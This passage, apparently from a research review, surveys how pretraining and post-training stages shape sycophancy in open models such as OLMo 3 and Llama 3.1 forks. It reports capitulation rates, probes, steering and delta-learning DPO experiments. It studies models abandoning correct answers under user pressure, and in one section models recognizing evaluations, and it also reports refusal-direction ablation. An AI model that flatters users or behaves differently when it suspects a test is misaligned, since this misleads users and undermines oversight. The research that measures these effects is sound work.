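The second user turn takes one of three main forms. The user may state an opinion ("I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), challenge the answer without naming an alternative ("Are you sure?"), or make a neutral remark, saying only that they have been looking at the question again this evening. The neutral remark is needed as a control because models also drop planted verdicts without any pressure. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pretraining, the model dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, close to chance.

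Huang and Cai measure capitulation as how often a model changes its verdict after an opposing opinion, minus how often it does so after a neutral remark. For the OLMo 3 7B base model, this difference was 54 percentage points. They measure deference by switching the user's stated opinion while keeping the planted verdict the same. In the same base model, switching that opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 84 percentage points on average. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that base models barely give way, although OLMo 3's mid-training had already included instruction data.

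### How much each assistant yields

Huang and Cai define the amount of yielding as the average of these differences over all items. In most lineages, the base model already yields. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, yields at its earliest published pretraining checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, the amount of yielding to an opposing opinion changed by a median of 11 points from base model to finished assistant, counting increases and decreases alike. Starting from the same OLMo 3 7B base model, the Instruct training route lowered it and the Think route raised it, each by about 15 points or less.

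The two Llama 3.1 forks show how much such a change depends on the training route. The table shows how much more often the models capitulate on the factual claims than after the neutral remark, in percentage points. The plain format marks each turn with "User:" or "Assistant:".

| Llama 3.1 fork, factual claims | Base | Tülu 3 | Meta Instruct | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain format | 6 | 12 | 22 | 25 |
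| 8B, chat template | 13 | 23 | 37 | 31 |
| 70B, plain format | 20 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| 70B, chat template | 23 | 15 | 11 | 26 |

At 8B, all three assistants yield more than the base model. A pair study would find a rise of 16 points in the plain format if it used Meta's assistant and 6 if it used Tülu 3, so its result would apply to one way of post-training the Llama base, not to post-training in general. At 70B, most of the changes reverse, and Meta's assistant yields less than Tülu 3 instead of more. De Marez and colleagues found a similar reversal at a smaller model size.

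Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant share an 8B base model but went through different later training. Hermes 3 yields slightly more than Meta's assistant in the plain format and less in the chat template, so the difference between them depends on the prompt format.

### Which questions each assistant yields on

Two models can yield to an opposing opinion equally often on average but on different questions. Suppose an opposing opinion raises one model's chance of changing its verdict by 40 percentage points on questions 1 and 2 and has no effect on questions 3 and 4. If a second model shows the reverse pattern, both average 20 points, but a test that includes only the questions that sway the first model will miss all those that sway the second. Huang and Cai call a model's list of per-question effects the item map and compute it in log-odds to avoid ceiling effects.

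On the peanut account in the 8B Llama fork, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's assistant only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai chose this example because the two assistants differed so much on it, which means it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

To compare whole maps, they ask how well an earlier or related checkpoint, the source, predicts the released model's map. Some questions are fragile even without pressure, and two models may share these simply because the questions are ambiguous. Huang and Cai therefore start with a prediction that uses only the source's behavior without pressure, meaning its answers after the neutral remark and after no remark at all. They then add the source's own pressure effects and measure how much the prediction improves on questions left out of the fitting. The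 result is a held-out partial $R^2$:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with unpressured answers and pressure effects}}{\text{squared error with unpressured answers only}}$$

Suppose that predicting the finished Tülu 3 8B model's behavior from the unpressured answers alone leaves a squared error of 200 (an invented figure). Adding the pressure effects of Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint would reduce the error to 30, which gives the reported $I$ of 0.85. Adding those of Meta's assistant would reduce it only to 162, an $I$ of 0.19. The actual calculation uses a separate starting error for each source. A value of 0 means the source's pressure effects do not improve the prediction, and a negative value means they make it worse.

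The table shows how well each source predicts the six finished assistants for which both SFT and DPO checkpoints are available. It covers moral accounts in the plain format, with the user stating an opposing opinion.

| Finished assistant | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 (Think) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 (Instruct) |
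| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 (Think) |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 (Instruct) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 (Meta) |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 (Hermes 3) |

The model's own DPO checkpoint predicts between 0.85 and 0.98 of what the unpressured answers leave unexplained. The best sibling predicts at most 0.44 and the base model at most 0.15. For bare challenges, the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.73 to 0.95 and the best sibling at most 0.25. The three assistants in the 8B Llama fork have little in common. When Huang and Cai pooled all 13 pressure messages, none of them scored above 0.12 at predicting another's map.

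The finished model is the DPO checkpoint after one more stage of training, so some resemblance between them is almost guaranteed. A high DPO value such as 0.93 therefore mainly shows that reinforcement learning changed the pattern little. Comparing the DPO and SFT checkpoints shows what DPO contributed. On the Think route, SFT had already set nearly the whole pattern, whereas DPO accounts for about half of it on the Instruct route and in Tülu 3 8B. Reinforcement learning sometimes has a larger effect, as in OLMo 2 32B, which acquired most of its final map during RLVR.

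A base model's map predicts little of the map the model has after post-training, with a median of 0.03 across 29 lineages. The map is not stable within pretraining either. In OLMo 3 7B, a checkpoint late in mid-training predicted the final mid-training checkpoint with an $I$ of 0.90, but that final checkpoint predicted the first checkpoint of the next pretraining stage with an $I$ of only 0.09.

Opinions and bare challenges also produce different maps. Across 17 finished models, a map measured with one wording of an opinion predicted the map for another wording with a median $I$ of 0.57, but the median between opinions and challenges was 0.02. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In three finished assistants, one set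 of heads carries a stated opinion, and a different set suppresses the model's original answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

The maps can help someone with limited time choose what to test. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict the fifth of the accounts on which an opposing opinion would most increase how often Tülu 3 70B changed its verdict, then checked their selection against the model's written replies. Of the 48 accounts selected, about 43 were correct when they used the model's own DPO checkpoint and 24 when they used a sibling. Random selection would get about 10 right.

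### Routes that use reinforcement learning alone

The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models are an exception because the base model predicts much of their maps. Huang and Cai pooled all 13 pressure messages for this comparison.

| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero model | Base model's $I$, plain format | Base model's $I$, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General chat | 0.81 | 0.20 |
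| Mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

One explanation is that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code provides little incentive to change how the model responds to an opinion. Training on instruction following directly rewards attention to what the user writes, and the map of the model trained this way differs most from the base model's. The amount of training may matter too, since the RL-Zero models also kept most of the base model's variety and gained little accuracy on some tasks.

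The exception largely disappears for three of the five models when they use the chat template. Huang and Cai state it for the plain format, and this does not establish that reinforcement learning generally preserves the base model's weak spots. The base model has had little practice with the template, so its answers there may poorly predict those of models that later learned to use it.

### What a fork cannot separate

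A fork keeps the base model fixed, but everything after it can vary. Meta's assistant, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 differ in their SFT examples, preference data, objectives, amount of training and order of stages. The peanut account shows that Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant have different weak spots, but comparing the two models can't show which of these differences is responsible.

Assistants with the same base model may also share later training. OLMo 3's Think and Instruct routes diverge only after the first round of SFT, yet the map of either finished model predicts little of the other's. Developers also draw on similar teacher models, which could make assistants alike for reasons unrelated to the base. Assistants that end up similar also need not have changed in the same way. The OLMo 3 Think and Instruct models ended with a similar variety of answers, but they lost variety at different stages.

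Comparing assistants that share a base model also can't show what the base contributes, because it is the same in all of them. That requires applying the same post-training to at least two bases. OLMo 2 comes close to such a test because Ai2 adapted the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. During DPO, Tülu 3 8B became less likely to give in to an objection that came with no argument, while OLMo 2 7B became more likely to. The difference may come from the base model, but Ai2 also changed parts of the recipe, which could explain it too.

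The most important missing comparison is between two runs of the same route, since each route in Huang and Cai's forks has only one published run. If Ai2 repeated the Tülu 3 8B recipe from the same Llama base with a different random seed, the two finished models might also yield on different questions. An $I$ near 0.9 between them would mean that the recipe determines which questions a model yields on. An $I$ near the 0.19 for Meta's assistant would mean that much of the difference between assistants that share a base model is chance, and that the weak spots found in one run are a poor guide to those in the next.

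## Internal directions and probes followed across checkpoints

Almost all the tests described so far score what a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. When a model answers wrongly, these tests can't show whether it lacks the information it needs or has it but doesn't use it. Researchers can look for that information in the activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. Since all checkpoints in a lineage descend from one base model, researchers can also take a pattern found in one checkpoint's activations and try it in another.

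### How directions and probes work

A direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text. If $A$ is a set of true statements and $B$ a set of false ones, the direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s \in A} h_\ell(s) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} h_\ell(s)$$

where $h_\ell(s)$ is the activation at that layer for the text $s$, often at its last token. Suppose that activations had only two components, and that they averaged (3, 1) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones. The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first component would separate the two kinds.

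A probe is a classifier that takes an activation as input. The simplest kind uses the direction as its weights. In the example, a new statement with the activation (2.6, 0.4) scores 2 × 2.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 5.2. True statements average 6 and false ones 2, so the probe labels the new statement true. Other probes learn their weights from labeled examples.

Researchers can also use a direction to intervene on a model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, and ablation removes their component along it. If adding a direction makes a model decline harmless requests, the direction can influence refusal, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the model may normally arrive at its refusals in some other way.

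A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish German chat messages written by students from those written by AI. They worked fairly well, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. The information was already in the text, so finding it in the activations reveals little about what the model does with it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example of a different way a probe can mislead. The correct answer is X or Y, and the model always gives X a score of 0. It gives Y a score of −1 when Y is correct and −2 when X is correct. The model therefore always answers X, but the correct answer can still be read from its score for Y. A probe could be right on every error the model makes even though no information was lost before the output.

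### What carries over from the base model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. One of their main sets consists of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and two models trained from it, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and Meta's Instruct model.

To locate factual knowledge, Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and stored its activations. They then ran it on the same statement with Seattle in place of Paris, replacing one activation at a time with the stored one. If the replacement moved the answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that activation carried part of the fact. Maps of these effects correlated at about 0.98 or more between the base model and each post-trained model on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model nearly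 always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones.

The truthfulness direction carried over almost completely. A probe from the base model classified the other two models' activations about as well as their own probes, differing by at most 3.8 percentage points on any of six sets of statements. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped true-or-false verdicts about as effectively as steering with a model's own.

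Refusal was different. The team derived the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it while the model responded to harmful requests or added it while the model responded to harmless ones. The table shows how many of 100 test requests each model refused, counting replies that began with phrases such as "I can't" as refusals.

| Requests refused | No intervention | Base direction | Tülu 3 SFT direction | Meta Instruct direction |
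|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direction removed: base | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Harmful, direction removed: Tülu 3 SFT | 99% | 99% | 79% | – |
| Harmful, direction removed: Meta Instruct | 98% | 95% | 36% | 1% |
| Harmless, direction added: base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Harmless, direction added: Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Harmless, direction added: Meta Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

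Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited use in its descendants. The results for Meta's model clearly support this, since the direction did almost nothing there. In the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, however, adding the direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing it had no effect, but removal was a weak test for this checkpoint, since removing even the checkpoint's own direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%.

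The Tülu 3 direction worked much better in Meta's model than the base direction did. Two separate post-training routes therefore produced similar refusal directions, which the base model did not yet have in that form. This fits the evidence that refusal grows sharply at SFT, but the experiment has no DPO checkpoint, so it can't show what happened later. The base model's direction may also mostly reflect the requests' subject matter rather than refusal, since that model refused only a fifth of the harmful requests.

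Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction does transfer from the assistant to the base model, as Kissane and co-authors had already reported in a 2024 post. A base model can thus act on a direction that it rarely uses by itself, which is consistent with the view that SFT makes an existing response more likely.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that change how concentrated the token probabilities are without changing which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the team concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Similar weights don't fully rule them out, though, because a neuron with unchanged weights can still be active more often or more strongly.

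### Persona directions from pretraining onward

A persona direction, or persona vector, is an internal direction for a character trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character, Alex, who had the trait or its opposite, and let the model continue a text about what Alex would do. A judge model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and only continuations that passed both checks went into the averages. The team then steered the model along the resulting direction and measured how much the trait score (0 to 100) rose on neutral prompts.

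Working directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on models that can write coherent text. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor direction barely worked by the end of pretraining. In the first version of Apertus 8B, the directions were already present in the earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, so they appeared at some unknown point before then.

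The directions kept changing after they first appeared. Their cosine similarity to the direction at the end of pretraining (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) started at about 0.3 and rose steadily. The texts the models wrote when playing a trait also changed. Cruelty for pleasure became more common in both models' evil texts, while indirectness declined in OLMo 3's sycophantic texts but not in Apertus's.

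Directions from early pretraining still steered the finished OLMo 3 Instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than creating them. Their evidence supports this for the ability to express a trait, which is separate from how often an assistant shows the trait without steering. Huang and Cai found that the questions on which a model yields to the user change greatly both during and after pretraining.

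The steering effects were also uneven. In a side experiment on different ways of eliciting the evil persona, steering raised the average score from below 2 to about 14. The standard deviation of the increase was often 25 points or more, so steering probably changed a minority of answers a lot and most answers very little.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the base model's directions to the SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. After SFT, steering was weaker only for the impolite persona. Steering toward evil and sycophancy weakened at DPO, and reinforcement learning weakened it only slightly further. The researchers describe this as persona suppression concentrated at DPO.

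For sycophancy, that description is misleading because a model that is harder to steer toward sycophancy is not necessarily less sycophantic. The measure is the score with steering minus the score without it, so it also falls when the unsteered model is more sycophantic and its score has less room to rise. In the output tests, OLMo 3 7B Instruct became slightly more likely to share the user's opinion at DPO and much more likely to give in to a bare objection.

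Steering toward evil worked better on the SFT checkpoint than on the base model. The prompt format is a likelier cause than easier extraction, since the post-trained models answered in their chat format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that directions are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but every direction in this comparison came from a pretraining checkpoint. The claim about DPO is based only on OLMo 3, because the Apertus comparison has only a base and a finished model. The finished Apertus model was easier to steer overall than the base model, except toward evil, where directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

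### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to treat a prompt as a test. If this changes how the model behaves, safety tests are a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied this tendency in six models, including OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B, which were tested at the base, SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints.

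They derived their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, each with one prompt that presented the other party as a real user and one that presented it as an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction separated real conversations with chatbots from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, though several other layers in the OLMo models did worse than chance.

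The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved markedly at SFT and then leveled off. SFT also changed the direction, with cosine similarities between the base model and the later checkpoints of 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed it further, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 among the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.

Honesty benchmarks and real chats differ in subject, length and wording, and the probe may partly respond to these differences, so this result doesn't quite establish that SFT made the models better at recognizing tests. Random directions did not separate the prompts as well, which rules out a generic effect but not a response to these differences. A stricter check would use benchmark questions written in the style of ordinary user messages.

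Heidari and colleagues also had a judge model look for signs in the models' replies that they were under evaluation.

| Replies with any sign of evaluation awareness | Base | SFT | DPO | Final Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Both measures rose at SFT, but at the last stage of the 32B model, the share of replies that mentioned a test rose by more than half while the probe did not improve. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score did not exceed 0.19 at any layer of any model, which is about what a random direction would give. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were not the ones that led the model to mention a test.

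Steering activations toward the evaluation side still raised the judge's score, by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B one. This effect grew with each training stage, although the probe's accuracy stayed level after SFT. The later stages apparently changed how strongly the output depends on the direction, which the probe's accuracy does not measure.

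### Representation and readout

A training stage can improve a model's answers by changing what its activations represent or by changing the readout, which is how the model turns those activations into an answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested recall of information in the prompt. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds unrelated tokens, and asks for the task paired with one of the names. The OLMo 2 7B base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts. Failures fell to 58 after SFT and then changed little, with 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model.

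The accuracy of a probe for the correct task also improved most at SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%, and then leveled off. The probe was more accurate than the model by about 27 points before SFT and about 10 points after. Better representation and better readout are both consistent with these numbers, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say the comparison can't establish which stage formed the representation. Their public release omits the batches of raw results behind the comparison, so outsiders can't yet check it.

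Over 2,400 steps of training OLMo 3's RL-Zero model for code, recall on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe showed no clear trend. With 300 prompts per checkpoint, the 8-point drop is about two standard errors, so the evidence for a real decline is only moderate. In a second analysis of the same branch, however, probes refitted at every checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. It is therefore unclear whether the information itself stayed intact.

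In the second analysis, the researchers also trained a probe on the base model and kept it frozen. Its accuracy fell to 71.4%, a drop about twice as large as that of the refitted probes. A frozen probe can fail because the information is gone or because the model now encodes it differently. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint helps distinguish these causes. Anyone who monitors a model with a probe should check it again after each update.

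Laubrock compared how well probes and the models' own answers distinguish AI-written from human-written texts, using six base models and their post-trained versions. Performance is measured by $d'$, which is 0 at chance (an AUROC of 0.5), about 1 at an AUROC of 0.76, and negative when the two kinds of text are ranked in reverse. The probes' median $d'$ was 1.35 on short chats, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers scored mostly near 0 and often below it.

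Post-training made these answers worse by 0.34 on average across the six families, and scores fell in 14 of 18 comparisons on identical prompts. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 both declined on the textbook summaries, and almost all of that decline came at SFT.

Performance at judging negated statements, such as the claim that a city in India is not in China, changed in the opposite direction. The highest possible $d'$ in this test is 4.54.

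| Negated statements, $d'$ | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, base model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe, final model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Answers, base model | 0.80 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Answers, after SFT | 3.36 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
| Answers, final model | 3.10 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In all three base models, probes correctly classified every negated statement as true or false, but only OLMo 3's base model answered accordingly. SFT fixed the other two models' answers and made OLMo 3's slightly worse. SFT seems to have changed only how the models use their internal representation of truth to answer, but the probes were already at maximum accuracy, so they couldn't have detected an improvement in the representation itself.

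Laubrock copied activations from the SFT checkpoint into the base model at selected tokens and measured how much of SFT's repair on negated statements this reproduced. In the upper layers, the repair came from the tokens after the statement, which tell the model to answer in one word. In lower layers, copying the activations of the statement itself reproduced 82% of the repair in OLMo 2 (at layer 12 of 32), but never more than 23% in Apertus. SFT therefore improved how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mostly changed the processing that comes afterwards, a difference that the models' answers alone would not have shown.

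These results also limit the finding that the truthfulness direction survives post-training. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, false negated statements scored higher than true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), as if the word "not" were missing. After SFT, the same kind of probe scored the true ones higher (+0.69 and +3.05). Du and colleagues did not use their negated statements in the truthfulness tests, and they studied different models, so the two results don't conflict. But a direction that is stable on simple statements can still change on others.

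The training data may explain why truth judgments improved and authorship judgments got worse. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which OLMo 2 also uses, and none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from that mixture plus 1,994 authorship judgments on news articles. On separate newspaper segments, $d'$ reached 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random labels. With correct labels, it fell to −0.58 on the chats, because features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship there. Probes detected authorship about as well as before in either case, so the added examples mainly changed the readout. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgments after OLMo 2's official SFT, and the cause of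 that decline remains unknown.

### Scoring training data along a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues used an activation direction to look for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 items from the opinion test, each in two versions that differed only in the final letter, which agreed with the user in one and disagreed in the other. The difference in average activations between the versions gave a sycophancy direction for the final checkpoint of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Steering along it could raise or lower the models' scores, confirming that it affects sycophancy.

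They then ran the training data of every stage through the model and measured how far the activations pointed along the direction. In two of the three families, preference data scored about as high on average as SFT data. But the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets, and SFT also had far more examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that exposure to sycophancy may therefore be greatest during SFT. Directions from the base checkpoints led to the same conclusions, so the result doesn't depend on taking the direction from a finished model that had already learned from the data.

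They also state that the scores don't prove a causal effect, partly because a score measures how the model responds to a text, while training depends on how the text changes the weights. If the model already gives a flattering response a high probability, training on it changes the weights little. The direction also comes from single letters in a forced choice, so on long responses about travel or programming it may respond to a polite tone or a user's stated opinion, even if the response doesn't agree with the user.

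Average scores are a particularly poor guide to preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. If the chosen and rejected responses in a dataset both score 8 for sycophancy, the average is high, but the pairs don't train the model to favor sycophancy. A dataset whose chosen responses score 3 and rejected ones 1 has a much lower average, yet every pair rewards the more sycophantic response. Reinforcement learning has no fixed responses to score, since the model writes its own.

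Volume has the same weakness. If two stages have equal average scores, the larger one has the greater total exposure by definition, whether or not the extra examples change anything. On the opinion test, for example, OLMo 3's largest rise came during reinforcement learning, which used only a small fraction of the number of prompts used in SFT.

A direct test would be to repeat SFT twice, once without the four highest-scoring datasets and once without an equal number of examples from low-scoring datasets instead. If sycophancy fell only in the first run, that would show that the high-scoring datasets help cause it.

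## Retraining a stage with its data or its objective changed

Ai2 published the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B along with the preference pairs and training settings for the next stage, DPO. Anyone with enough computing power can start from the same weights and rerun DPO with one thing changed, such as the model that writes the chosen responses, using the official DPO checkpoint as the control. These runs can test combinations of data and objective that the released checkpoints don't cover, and they take less compute than a full training run because they skip pretraining and SFT.

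Blank and colleagues found that capitulation rose sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, then retrained a stage with its data or its objective changed. Unless stated otherwise, the capitulation rates below come from their 11 objections that name no alternative answer.

### The parts of the preference data

The preference data for OLMo 3 Instruct has three parts. About 125,000 pairs use the simplest form of delta learning, in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared them. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models. Ettinger and colleagues had first tried to update the Tülu 3 method with this newer judge and a newer pool of models, but the resulting pairs were no better than the older OLMo 2 preference data and sometimes worse. The last 10,000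 pairs are multi-turn conversations. For their final turns, GPT-4o or Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

Blank and colleagues trained one model on each of the two large parts, starting from the SFT checkpoint and keeping Ai2's settings.

| OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full data (official) | 31.6% |
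| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |

The GPT-judged pairs produced 45% of the official rise, and the delta-learning pairs produced a larger rise than the official one. The two parts contain the same number of pairs, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. The paper's text gives 35% for the delta-learning run and its full table gives 38.1%, but both figures are above the official checkpoint's.

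### Learning from a difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of this kind can train a model to outperform both of its teachers. Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer before they trained it on responses with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
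|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number of headings, because the model already wrote more than three. DPO with chosen responses that also had three headings raised the number to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had almost no effect when the chosen and rejected responses both had three headings. The jump therefore required both a contrastive objective and a difference in the number of headings between the two responses. SFT can also exceed its data, since training on responses with nine headings made the model write more than nine.

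The DPO loss explains why the student can overshoot. Suppose that teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C(y \mid x)$ and $p_R(y \mid x)$. The best way to guess which of two responses came from $C$ is to compare their values of $\log(p_C/p_R)$. DPO trains the implicit reward to make this guess, so a student trained to completion would end up at

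$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In an invented example, a student gives in to an objection 10% of the time, the chosen teacher 20%, and the rejected teacher 5%. With a $\beta$ of 1, giving in gets a weight of 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 and standing firm gets 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.76. The trained student therefore gives in about 35% of the time, more often than either teacher. SFT on the chosen teacher's replies would bring the student's rate to 20%.

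Delta learning appealed to Ai2 because the same overshoot can improve a model's abilities. Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and kept the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data, but had Qwen2.5 3B write new chosen responses and Qwen2.5 1.5B write new rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official pairs, although Qwen2.5 3B itself averaged only 57.5. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO on pairs from weaker models raised the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

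These gains depend on the teachers and the student. The Tülu 3 student got worse when Qwen2.5 72B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 32B or 14B wrote the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained several small models on pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3 4B or 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The average benchmark score changed by −1.0 to +1.6 points. The teacher pair behind half of OLMo 3's preference data therefore does not improve every student.

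### Which teachers make a student capitulate

Blank and colleagues reasoned that a student that learns the difference between its teachers should also learn the difference in how often they give in to objections. Qwen3 32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers after a bare objection, and Qwen3 0.6B abandoned 0.6%. To test their reasoning, the team kept the prompts of the delta-learning pairs and had nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new responses. They trained 15 new students, always pairing teachers of the same family.

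They then compared each student's capitulation rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the chosen and rejected teachers. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.76. A line through the published rates rises by about 4.4 points each time $s_C/s_R$ doubles. The GPT-judged data also fell near the line when the team averaged the teachers' rates, weighted by how many responses each contributed.

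Reversing the original labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, cut capitulation to 0.6%. The prompts, responses and objective stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that DPO has no built-in tendency to make a model capitulate.

The table shows eight of the runs. The SFT checkpoint's rate, for comparison, was 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
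|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |

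A chosen teacher's own capitulation rate is a poor guide to its student's. Llama 3.1 8B capitulated more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but its student capitulated less than Qwen3 32B's did.

The ratio is a less certain guide than the fit suggests, because the larger teacher usually capitulates more. The student might be learning something else that separates large models from small ones, such as a readiness to do what the latest message asks. Only two pairs of teachers can distinguish these explanations, because in both the larger model capitulates less, and their results conflict. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, the student capitulated more when the larger model wrote the chosen responses, which the ratio does not predict. With OLMo 2 32B and 7B, it capitulated more when the smaller model wrote them, which the ratio does predict.

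Much of the fit also depends on one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B. The published tables have 16 pairs, including the original one, and the six that involve this teacher have far more extreme ratios than the rest. Without those six pairs, $R^2$ falls to about 0.2. The result is solid for large gaps between teachers but is weak evidence about ordinary gaps.

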